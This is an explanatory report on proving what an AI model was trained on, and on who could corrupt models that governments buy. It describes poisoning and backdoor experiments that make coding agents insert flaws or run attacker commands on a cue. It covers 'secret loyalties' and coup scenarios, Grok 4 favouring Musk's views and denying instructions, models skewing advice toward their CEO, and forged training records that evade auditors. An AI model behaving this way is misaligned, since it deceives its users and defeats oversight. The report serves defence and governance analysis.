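# Proving what an AI model was trained on, and why governments may need proof that it was not corrupted

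## What does it mean to prove how a model was trained?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers. Its developer trains it by having computers work through an enormous collection of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers as they go. Whoever chooses the data therefore has a lot of influence over what the model will do. Buyers and regulators often want to know what the data was, but they mostly have to take the developer's word for it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that such claims rest on "trust and reputation". Proving how a model was trained means replacing some of that trust with evidence that would be reliable even if the developer were lying.

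### How data becomes weights

Engineers call the numbers weights. Each one sets how strongly one small part of the network influences another. Nobody writes them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, the main difference from ordinary software is that the model learns from examples instead of following written instructions.

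Training usually starts from random weights. The computer takes a batch, which is a small slice of the data, and has the model predict something about it (for a language model, typically the next word). It measures how wrong the prediction was, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. That is one update step. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write it as a function:

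f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

Here θᵢ stands for the weights before the step and dᵢ for the batch. The term sᵢ is the optimizer state, a set of running statistics from earlier steps that help determine how far to move each weight. The step produces new weights and a new state, which both go into the next step. A training run repeats this operation many times. During the run, developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

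Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model for use, with smaller sets of chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, so the firm selling a model may know the history of only the last one. Reinforcement learning also generates much of its data during the run, so no complete dataset exists to declare beforehand. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a case that the checking method of Choi and colleagues does not cover.

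A buyer who is suspicious of ordinary software can ask for the source code and look for the offending line, but a model's weights contain no such line. Each training document changes a huge number of weights by a tiny amount, and each weight holds the sum of those changes. Different changes can add up to the same total, so even someone who holds every weight cannot deduce a unique history from them. Choi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a dishonest developer presents the finished weights as the starting point and reports a training run of zero steps. That record leads to exactly the right weights but shows nothing about how they were produced. Some traces of the data do survive in the weights, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work arguing that statistical tests on a finished model cannot reliably confirm or refute that training used a particular data record.

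Outsiders often don't have access even to the weights. If the developer offers only an API (a connection through which customers send questions and receive answers), they can study little besides the answers. An open-weight release adds the weights and the network's design. Only a release of the kind Liu and Sharma call open training adds the training data, procedure and settings. Little information is public about most advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that trade secrets are sometimes a fair reason for this.

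### What a developer might claim

"We can vouch for this model" could mean several things, and they differ a lot in how hard they are to prove.

| The developer's claim | An everyday example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| We used this data (an inclusion claim). | A hospital's supplier says its model learned from the current dosing guidelines. | History |
| We did not use this data (an exclusion claim). | A novelist hears that her books stayed out of the training set. | History |
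| We used nothing undeclared. | A bank receives a list of training sources, with an assurance that the list is complete. | History |
| We followed this procedure. | A clinic shares patient records on condition that training adds noise to blur each patient's contribution. | History |
| The model serving you is the one the auditor checked. | A company pays for an approved model and cannot see whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper one. | Identity |
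| The model has no hidden behaviour. | A government office hears that its coding assistant will never slip in a security hole when a certain name appears. | Behaviour |

The claim that nothing undeclared went into training matters more than the other claims. With a complete list of the training data, a verifier can simply look up whether a given book is on it. If the list may be incomplete, a claim that the book was excluded means only that it is missing from the data the developer chose to show. Liu and Sharma therefore design their system to establish first that a model came from a stated stream of data with no undeclared updates, and then to answer questions about single items on that basis.

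Only the claim about hidden behaviour concerns what the model does. The others concern what happened during training, or which file is which, and evidence for them doesn't show whether the model has hidden behaviour. A developer could describe the training data accurately and in full, and the data could still contain material that somebody planted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) likewise points out that checking that a model file has arrived unaltered cannot rule out a backdoor already inside it.

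Existing cryptographic systems mostly prove facts about a model's history or identity. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts them by what they certify. Some show that a particular model produced a particular answer, and others show that a developer carried out each update step on the stated data. A third group certifies one property of the training, such as the added noise in the clinic example. The closest any of them comes to certifying behaviour is a proof that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. This test is useful, but it can miss a hidden behaviour that appears only on other inputs.

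### Prover and verifier

A prover, usually the developer, makes a claim about a model, and a verifier, such as a buyer, regulator or auditor, checks it. They need to agree on a protocol for what the prover records and hands over and what the verifier tests.

A good protocol passes honest provers, which cryptographers call completeness, and fails dishonest ones, which they call soundness. Neither result has to be certain, but the probability of each should be stated. Choi and colleagues require the verifier to accept a true record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where neither δ₁ nor δ₂ may exceed one half. Because that limit is lenient, a buyer would want to see the actual error rates.

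When a verifier reruns only a sample of the training steps, soundness depends on how many steps the prover forged. Suppose the verifier reruns each recorded step with a probability of 1 in 100, the prover cannot predict which, and rerunning a forged step always exposes it. A prover who forged a single step escapes detection 99 times out of 100. With 100 forged steps the chance of escape is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 500 it falls below 1%. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less compute than repeating the whole run will almost certainly miss a lie about a few data points, so they concentrate on lies about a substantial fraction of the data. This is a serious limitation if a prover has reason to lie about only a few data points.

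The meaning of "verified training" also depends on who trusts whom, so two products advertised with that phrase could offer quite different guarantees. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. When a developer audits its own model, the verifier can see the training data and assume that the training was honest. An outside auditor can also see the data but may not be able to assume honest training. In what the paper calls certification, the two sides distrust each other. The verifier does not get the data, and the prover may have departed from any prescribed step. This last arrangement is a natural fit for a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Choi and colleagues assume an easier case, in which the verifier can see the data and the weights and will keep them secret.

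### Fingerprints and the four-document example

Nearly every method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and finding two different files with the same string is infeasible in practice, so the string serves as a fingerprint. Working back from the fingerprint to an unknown file is also infeasible in practice. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Under an older hash function, HAVAL, the fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins b89c551c, and changing "dog" to "cog" gives one that begins 60983bb8.

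A documentation page called *Merkle Trees*, from a service that timestamps files, has a worked example that can stand in for a very small training set. It has four documents: a thesis, a recording of someone's predictions, a recipe and a poem. The service computes a fingerprint for each with SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output is 64 characters long. It joins the fingerprints of the thesis and the recording end to end and hashes the result, then does the same for the recipe and the poem. Finally it joins the two new fingerprints and hashes once more. Showing only the first eight characters of each:

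```
37f6a60a  (root)
├── cd1dc61a
│   ├── 52a0412d  thesis
│   └── 34f1b141  recording
└── 80a9e67a
    ├── 605d83fa  recipe
    └── 8f434346  poem
```

This structure is a Merkle tree, and the value at the top is its root. A developer who publishes the root before training has made a commitment to the dataset. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, which means the published value reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, which means nobody can later produce different contents that match it.

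Suppose a verifier asks a year later whether the recipe was in the dataset. The developer hands over the recipe and two fingerprints, 8f434346 (the poem) and cd1dc61a (the thesis and recording together). The verifier hashes the recipe to get 605d83fa, joins that to the poem's fingerprint and hashes to get 80a9e67a, then joins cd1dc61a to the front and hashes again to get 37f6a60a. This matches the published root, which shows that the recipe was in the dataset without the verifier having to read the other three documents. If the developer had altered one letter of the recipe in the meantime, its fingerprint and every value above it would differ, and the check would fail.

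Proofs stay short even for large datasets. Each level of the tree halves the number of fingerprints, so a proof for a dataset of a million documents needs about 20 accompanying fingerprints, compared with two in this example. A fingerprint doesn't fully hide its document, because anyone who receives the poem's fingerprint can hash a poem they suspect and compare the two. Practical schemes therefore mix a secret random value into each document before hashing it.

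The same technique can help verify which model is serving a customer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to the intermediate values of the calculation behind an answer, then opens a small random sample of them. The argument assumes that models that behave differently also produce clearly different intermediate values. In exchange, a proof takes milliseconds to produce instead of minutes.

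Fingerprints work less well for exclusion claims. A search for the recipe's fingerprint will miss a copy with one comma moved, even though training on either version would have much the same effect on the model.

In the four-document example, a matching root shows integrity, meaning that the data has not changed unexpectedly. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partner agencies, recommends hashes for checking this. Provenance is broader and covers the whole chronology of a system and its data, including where they originated, who owned them, where they were kept and what changed, according to the glossary entry *provenance* from NIST, the US standards institute. The matching root does not show who wrote the poem or why, and nothing in the tree connects the documents to any set of weights.

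### Assertion, signed statement, proof

Suppose the developer announces on a web page, "We trained this model on these four documents and nothing else." This is a claim without proof. If it is false, the developer may lose some of its reputation, but only if someone finds out.

A developer could sign a statement about how it trained a model. A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and without the secret key it is infeasible to produce a valid signature for a different message. A signed statement about what someone ran or produced is called an attestation. Tan and colleagues propose that developers sign claims about their data, code and settings, and tie each claim to the fingerprint of the exact model file so that nobody can attach it to another file. The organisation receiving the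 model would then quarantine or block files with insufficient evidence.

This works against forgers and anyone who tampers with the file on its way to the customer, but it does little against a developer who signs a false statement. The NSA guidance urges customers to consider requiring model providers to formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data, which has the same weakness. The certification gives the customer someone to hold responsible but no way to check the claim. Because it covers only known compromised data, it also leaves out any poisoned data that nobody has noticed yet.

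A proof is evidence that the verifier can check without trusting the prover. To supply the missing connection between the four documents, it would have to show that this dataset, put through this procedure, produced these weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* traces this goal to a line of research called Proof-of-Learning, which aimed to show that a training process had taken place. Without such a proof, a developer might report only a hash of the final model.

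Proofs depend on assumptions too, and some are much easier to accept than others. Liu and Sharma's security argument depends on a cheat being unable to find two inputs with the same hash, which most cryptographers would accept for a modern hash function. Their faster, practical version also depends on the trainer being unable to forge or extract the workings of a deliberately scrambled program running on the trainer's own machine. They call this an engineering assumption, and it is considerably harder to accept. Researchers also use "proof" for methods that fall short of a mathematical proof. Choi and colleagues named their goal Proof-of-Training-Data, a protocol for convincing a verifier which data produced a set of weights, but they describe their checks as "not provably robust" and offer them as a first proposal for others to attack.

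## Who could corrupt a model, and why would a government need proof?

A buyer might need protection from people other than a developer who lies about training data. An honest developer can unknowingly sell a model that somebody else corrupted. A dishonest chief executive could also corrupt a model at a company with thousands of honest employees. The evidence that would satisfy a buyer depends on which of these people the buyer is worried about.

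Governments have a lot at stake if the AI models they use are corrupted. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank IAPS, cites an Ernst & Young finding that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times per week. It also cites figures showing that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later, while the number of contracts rose from 254 to 657. Although these contract figures are three years old and potential value isn't money spent, they point to growing use of AI.

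Many of these users rely on the same few models, so one corrupted model could affect a lot of work. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that Chinese intelligence poisons a coding assistant so that it writes subtle security holes, but only into American software. The developer finds out nine months later, and nobody can tell which of the code written in the meantime is safe.

### What someone might plant

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes the model advance the attacker's interests. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because developers measure performance all the time. Subversion varies in degree. A systematic ideological bias shows up consistently, so evaluators can find it by asking enough politically sensitive questions, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A basic backdoor can stay dormant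 through every test that lacks its cue. The most extreme form, which Banerjee and Aarne call a sophisticated secret loyalty, needs no cue, and the model schemes for the attacker across many situations.

Other researchers use "secret loyalty" more broadly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, applies the term to any model that advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The paper calls that actor the principal. As Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the definition, somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally, and such loyalties vary along two dimensions:

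- **Activation breadth** is how widely the loyalty is active. It may need one particular cue, or the model may look for opportunities in everything it does.
- **Action breadth** is how freely the model chooses what to do. It may have one fixed action, or it may use its own judgement about what would help the principal.

A coding model that inserts one known flaw whenever a certain contractor's name appears has a narrow trigger and a narrow behavior. A model that looks for ways to help a particular minister in every document it drafts, and picks its own methods, is broad in both. A model can also combine the two, for example by behaving normally until it receives a password and then improvising.

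This definition includes intent, which is hard to establish from behaviour. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to look up Musk's opinions before answering some sensitive questions. In one answer about a mayoral election, reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Grok compared a candidate's proposals with "Elon's vision". The news agency AFP found in its own tests that Grok cited Musk only on certain questions. When AFP asked whether it had instructions to consult him, Grok answered that it did not.

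xAI's explanation, which Fortune (2025) quoted, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that xAI had made it, and therefore searched for what the company or Musk had said. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI then changed the model's standing instructions to say that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and promised a fix to the underlying model. Willison (2025), who wrote about the behaviour on his weblog, also saw a good chance that nobody had intended it. If so, Grok 4 had an undisclosed tilt towards its owner, which falls short of a secret loyalty.

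Biases that nobody planted may be common in AI models. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) placed eight frontier models from different laboratories in an imaginary company and found that, without being told to, they skewed their recommendations towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to. A tester who catches a model favouring a minister would therefore not know whether someone had planted the preference. Reliable training records could help settle the question when more behavioural tests probably couldn't.

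### People outside the company

Someone who can only post text on the web has the least access of any attacker. But that text may still end up in a training set, because developers collect much of their pre-training data from public pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text such an attacker would need. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, ran the study jointly.

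Researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a particular cue and write normally otherwise. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text, which for 250 documents was 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

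Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an implausible amount of text, so bigger models seemed safer. But if a few hundred documents are enough whatever the size of the dataset, a bigger dataset helps the attacker by offering more places to plant them. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

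However, a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is very different from one that serves espionage. Anthropic stresses in its own account of the study that the backdoors were simple and the behaviours low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment with a different planted behaviour, further training on clean data slowly weakened that behaviour.

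Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether behaviour planted during pre-training survives later training on clean data. They poisoned only the pre-training data, so that a cue in the prompt would make the model run a command chosen by the attacker. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent, a system that runs commands on a user's computer. They gave the agent 32 tries at each test prompt containing a cue and counted the prompts on which it ran the attacker's command at least once. With a cue that could occur naturally in a user's request, it did so on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Without the cue, the models almost never ran the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary capability tests.

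These results took roughly half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using a cue that had already worked less well, the rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. A useful backdoor that survives post-training seems to need much more material than a gibberish one, at least in small models.

Getting the text into a dataset is uncertain too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when outsiders try to add text to someone else's web page, the text has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. Applied across the web, this would still affect about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to one large open dataset. The planted behaviour in the study was a preference for one company over a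 rival, and clean post-training removed more of it in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, and under 15% remained in one with 709 million.

Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained more of it. A speculative explanation is that a constant preference affects ordinary answers, which clean examples can correct, whereas clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's cue. The disagreement matters because commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments. Both 2026 studies used smaller models than Souly and colleagues did, and the largest model in any published pre-training experiment of this kind appears to have 13 billion weights. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this.

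At least one reported case happened outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

A developer's honesty doesn't help against this kind of attacker, because even a complete and accurate list of the training data would include the poisoned pages.

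A foreign intelligence service can do all of this and can also break into a company's network or recruit someone who works there. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the likeliest attackers, given their budgets and record of sabotaging other critical technology. The main deterrent is the diplomatic consequences if somebody traces the attack back to them. Inside access matters because most post-training data is private, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect companies vet it less carefully than text from the web.

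If an intruder alters the training data before the developer computes its fingerprints, later checks won't reveal the change, because the fingerprints will match the altered data. An intruder could also replace the finished weights with a corrupted copy. Checking the copy against a fingerprint of the real weights would expose the swap, unless the intruder had also stolen the company's signing key and used it to sign a new fingerprint.

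### People inside the company

Employees don't need to break in, and they know where the monitoring is weak. In 2025, xAI blamed two incidents on insiders or unsanctioned changes. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that an employee had pushed through an unapproved change that briefly stopped Grok from giving results that said Musk and Donald Trump "spread misinformation". Three months later, Grok began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company blamed an unauthorised modification and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process.

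Both changes were to the model's standing instructions, which are much easier to alter and correct than its weights, and users noticed them quickly. But a buyer who relies on a supplier's internal review should expect the same weakness in training. An employee who can edit both the training data and the log of what went into it can hide the tampering, and the log would still carry the company's genuine signature.

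A company's assurances, even signed ones, don't protect against its own leaders, because they decide what the company signs. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest parallel because regulators tested its cars and the cars passed.

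Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could help someone seize power without much of the human help that even dictators need. Soldiers and civil servants have to carry out orders, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design could do much of this work instead, and it would refuse only if somebody had trained it to.

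A small group could exploit this in several ways. Leaders might openly insist that AI workers or military robots obey them personally. They might have AI systems built with secret loyalties. Or they might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan and to hack other people's systems. These methods reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey without question could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, and no human employee would need to know. That generation would help design its successors, one of which might eventually control the army's drones or communications. The army would probably test what it bought, but the corruption would have happened several generations earlier. The plotters also wouldn't need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

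Forethought ranks a company's leaders above foreign states and government officials as a source of secret loyalties because the leaders control the staff, the computing power and, increasingly, AI systems that can do the staff's work. Its argument depends on three things all happening. AI must become much more capable than it was in April 2025, governments must give it real power, and auditors must miss the loyalty. Forethought accepts that secretly planting a loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult when it made this argument.

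Whether a corrupted model is caught depends largely on the auditors. Detection methods will improve, and a leader who expected to be caught would have little reason to corrupt a model. But Davidson and colleagues argue that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the weights and training data. A government can do little about auditors having weaker AI, but it could require enough access in a purchasing contract.

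### Officials of the buying government

An official who never touches the weights can still help write the requirements, choose the supplier and decide which tests count. Davidson and colleagues describe a head of state who pushes for military systems to obey the commander-in-chief, while the rush to deploy them leaves it unclear whether orders or the law come first. No proof about training would expose this as a fault, because the developer could prove that it had trained exactly the model the government ordered.

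An official could also work with a willing insider at the company to give the model a hidden loyalty. The government's own inspectors might then answer to the person they ought to catch. If a legislature or court only hears from the executive branch that a model passed, it is again relying on someone's word, because a proof gives assurance only to those who check it.

### How strong is the sceptic's case?

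Nobody has publicly identified a deployed model with a deliberate secret loyalty. This is some evidence that none exists, though weak, since a successful one would go undetected. Outsiders noticed Grok 4's habit soon after its release, which suggests that a crude bias in a popular model won't stay secret for long. A loyalty triggered only by a rare cue could stay hidden much longer. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that testers who see only the models' answers fail to find them.

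The sceptic may also doubt that current models could do much for someone who planted a secret loyalty in them. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay from October 2025, argued that someone who did this to Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model from that year, would gain nothing valuable, because the model was not intelligent enough to make use of the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne likewise judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker. Models have improved quickly since then, so neither judgement is much evidence about current ones. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* makes a more durable point, that subtly favouring someone is very different from planning strategically on their behalf, and that experiments have shown only the former.

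This is a serious objection to the coup scenario, but a much weaker one to the scenario of a coding model that inserts a flaw when given a cue, because that requires no scheming. Hu and colleagues got similar behavior from a model with 4 billion weights.

Banerjee's later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), gives three conditions for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe. The principal must be able to train the loyalty as intended, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to act on it. Banerjee thinks AI developers have already met, or nearly met, the first condition. Training could instead produce a model that misbehaves everywhere and so gives itself away, but the loyalties planted in the two experiments the essay cites did not have this effect. The second condition is the least certain, since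 developers can read a model's written reasoning, which investigators cannot do with a human spy. The third would hold once AI can do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

Perhaps ordinary security is enough. Access controls, tamper-proof logs and staff checks would make it much harder for intruders and rogue employees to corrupt a model, and they cost less than some of the exotic cryptography that researchers propose. Banerjee also gives reasons why a secret loyalty is easier to defend against than a model that develops bad goals by accident. Defenders can plant loyalties in their own models and study the traces. If attackers have to use AI systems to do the research, defenders can monitor what humans ask those systems to do. Once defenders catch a culprit, they can lock that person out. The list of likely principals, meaning those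 a model might secretly serve, is short, at around 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training. One principal is also unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, so a government could have models from rival companies check each other's work.

These are good reasons to think the problem is manageable, but most of them are weaker when the suspect runs the company. Someone has to keep the logs of what humans ask the AI researchers to do, and Banerjee acknowledges that senior executives can bypass monitoring. Cross-checking between companies works only while several have comparable models, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one will pull ahead. Ordinary security is therefore a reasonable defense against outsiders who break in and against most employees. It does little about poisoned web pages, which the company itself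 collects as training data, and it can't stop the people in charge of security from corrupting the model themselves. A buyer who wants protection from those people needs evidence that the company's leaders cannot fake.

Some of the evidence has to exist before anyone needs it, so a government that waits until the danger is less speculative may be too late to get it. Nobody can go back and make a commitment to the training data of a finished model. If today's models help build the next generation and leave no reliable record of their own training, even a perfect record of the next generation's training will leave out part of what shaped those models.

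## Can the finished model reveal what it was trained on?

A buyer who has a finished model but no record of its training can still look for traces of the data in the model. A language model tends to predict a document from its training data slightly better than a similar document from elsewhere, because training reduced its errors on the first one. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a particular item was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that the method could work on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using only the models' predictions.

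For a language model, the usual measure is loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that come next. If it gives each word of a paragraph a probability of 1/8, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.1 per word. If it gives each word of a comparable paragraph only 1/16, the loss is about 2.8. The lower loss suggests that the developer trained on the first paragraph, but that paragraph might simply be easier to predict, perhaps because it is full of stock phrases.

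### How often would an accusation be wrong?

An author who wants to convince a court, or a buyer who wants to hold a supplier to a contract, has to know a test's false-positive rate, which is the share of unused items that the test flags. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 books, 500 of which the developer used. The test flags 60% of the used books (300) and 5% of the unused ones (475), so only 300 of the 775 accusations, or 39%, are right. If the test flagged just 0.1% of the unused books, it would make about 10 false accusations, and 97% of its accusations would be right.

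Researchers who control the training can measure this rate by training some models with an item and others without it, then comparing the losses. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) did this for models with up to 1 billion weights in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In practical settings, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test would pick out the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

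Fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses chosen examples, leaves clearer traces than pre-training. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test that looks at the words a model gets wrong and checks whether it still gave the correct word a raised probability. On GPT-2, a small and old model, the test identified 66.3% of the fine-tuning texts with a false-positive rate of 1%. A buyer might therefore learn something about the last stage of a model's training even if they can't identify the pre-training data.

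Pre-training data is harder to detect because most documents appear only a few times among billions. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open models whose developers published all the pre-training data, so the copies of each text could be counted. The loss signal was flat, within noise, whether a text had 1 copy or as many as 1,000.

A membership inference test may also flag the wrong document. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag items that closely resemble a training item but were not in the training data. A developer accused in court could show the judge how often this happens.

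The false-positive rate for a commercial model is unknown, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure it. The rate is how often the test would flag this book if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it would require repeating the training many times without the book, but outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and each repetition would be very expensive.

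Testers have tried to get around this by running the test on texts that the developer cannot have used. Zhang and colleagues consider several ways of choosing them:

- **Later texts.** A newspaper could compare its old articles with ones it published after the developer stopped collecting data. The newer articles mention newer events, so the model may find them harder to predict even if it never trained on the old ones.
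- **Texts from just before and just after the cut-off date.** These are more alike, but the method says nothing about older material. The stated date may also be wrong, or the developer may have copied that particular website a year earlier.
- **Unpublished drafts.** Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still predict the published version better, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter.

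The last example is the most damaging because the problem would remain even if loss could be measured perfectly. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the developer may have trained on their writing instead of the published text.

### Planting evidence beforehand

A data owner who plans ahead can avoid these problems with a canary, a random string hidden in a document before publication. Suppose a news site generates 1,000 possible strings, picks one at random and puts it in the invisible code of a web page. It later measures a model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never trained on the page, the chosen string is no more likely than any other to have one of the 10 lowest losses, so the chance of this happening is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, the false-positive rate for a string that ranks in the lowest k out of a set X is

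FPR ≤ k / |X|

This holds for any model and any training data, as long as the choice was random and did not influence the rest of the data. A canary works, unlike the name of a novel's title character, because people are unlikely to quote a meaningless hidden string.

A government agency could use the same method. If it lends records to a contractor on condition that they stay out of training, it could plant canaries in them and test the contractor's next model. This could expose a breach but couldn't rule one out. The contractor might have filtered out the canaries and trained on the rest of the records, or a canary that appeared only a few times might have left no trace.

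Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The owner can watermark text by using a secret random key to favour certain words slightly, then look for the same preference in the model's output. This can work when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked, although 5% of a web-scale dataset is far more than most owners could supply. The owner can also get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The model could have learned the passage from a copy on somebody else's website, so this is stronger evidence that the model was trained on the passage than of where the developer got it.

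### Why absence is harder to show

In the example of the 10,000 books, the test missed 200 of the 500 that the developer had used. A negative result for one book is therefore only weak evidence that it was absent, and for pre-training data it may be almost no evidence. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor. That number is well within the range where copies of a text left no measurable signal in OLMo-2 and Pythia, although the comparison is loose because the poisoned documents were not identical copies.

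Better tests would not fully solve this, because different data can produce the same weights. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, and each training step moves w a tenth of the way towards the average of a batch of numbers. Starting from w = 0, one step on either {2, 4} or {1, 5} gives w = 0.3. Someone who sees only the final weight cannot tell whether the number 4 was in the data.

Real training also averages over a batch, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use this to forge training records. The forger keeps the genuine checkpoints and finds each step whose batch contained the unwanted item. For each of these steps, the forger draws many random batches from the rest of the data, calculates the update each would have caused, and records the batch whose update is closest to the real one.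 A verifier who reruns the step gets almost exactly the recorded checkpoint, and the item appears nowhere in the record. Larger batches make this easier because their averages differ less from one another. With batches of 1,000 handwritten digits, the forged updates were only about 10⁻⁶ away from the real ones.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) turned this into a defence against membership inference. A developer accused of using an item produces a forged training record that omits it. This worked for at least 98.8% of the items in a dataset of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in a dataset of small photographs. It failed for outliers, because no combination of ordinary items has the same effect as a very strange one. A poisoned document with a bizarre cue might be such an outlier, which would help the verifier, but the experiments used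 small image classifiers and did not test poisoned text.

Even an honest rerun of training doesn't match the original exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this noise in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* and found that existing forgeries usually produce larger errors. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the noise in two of the number formats tested, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a low-precision format common in large-scale training. Replacing one item in a batch of 100 was harder to detect. In bfloat16 the error was sometimes no larger than the noise, though the forger could not count on this at every step.

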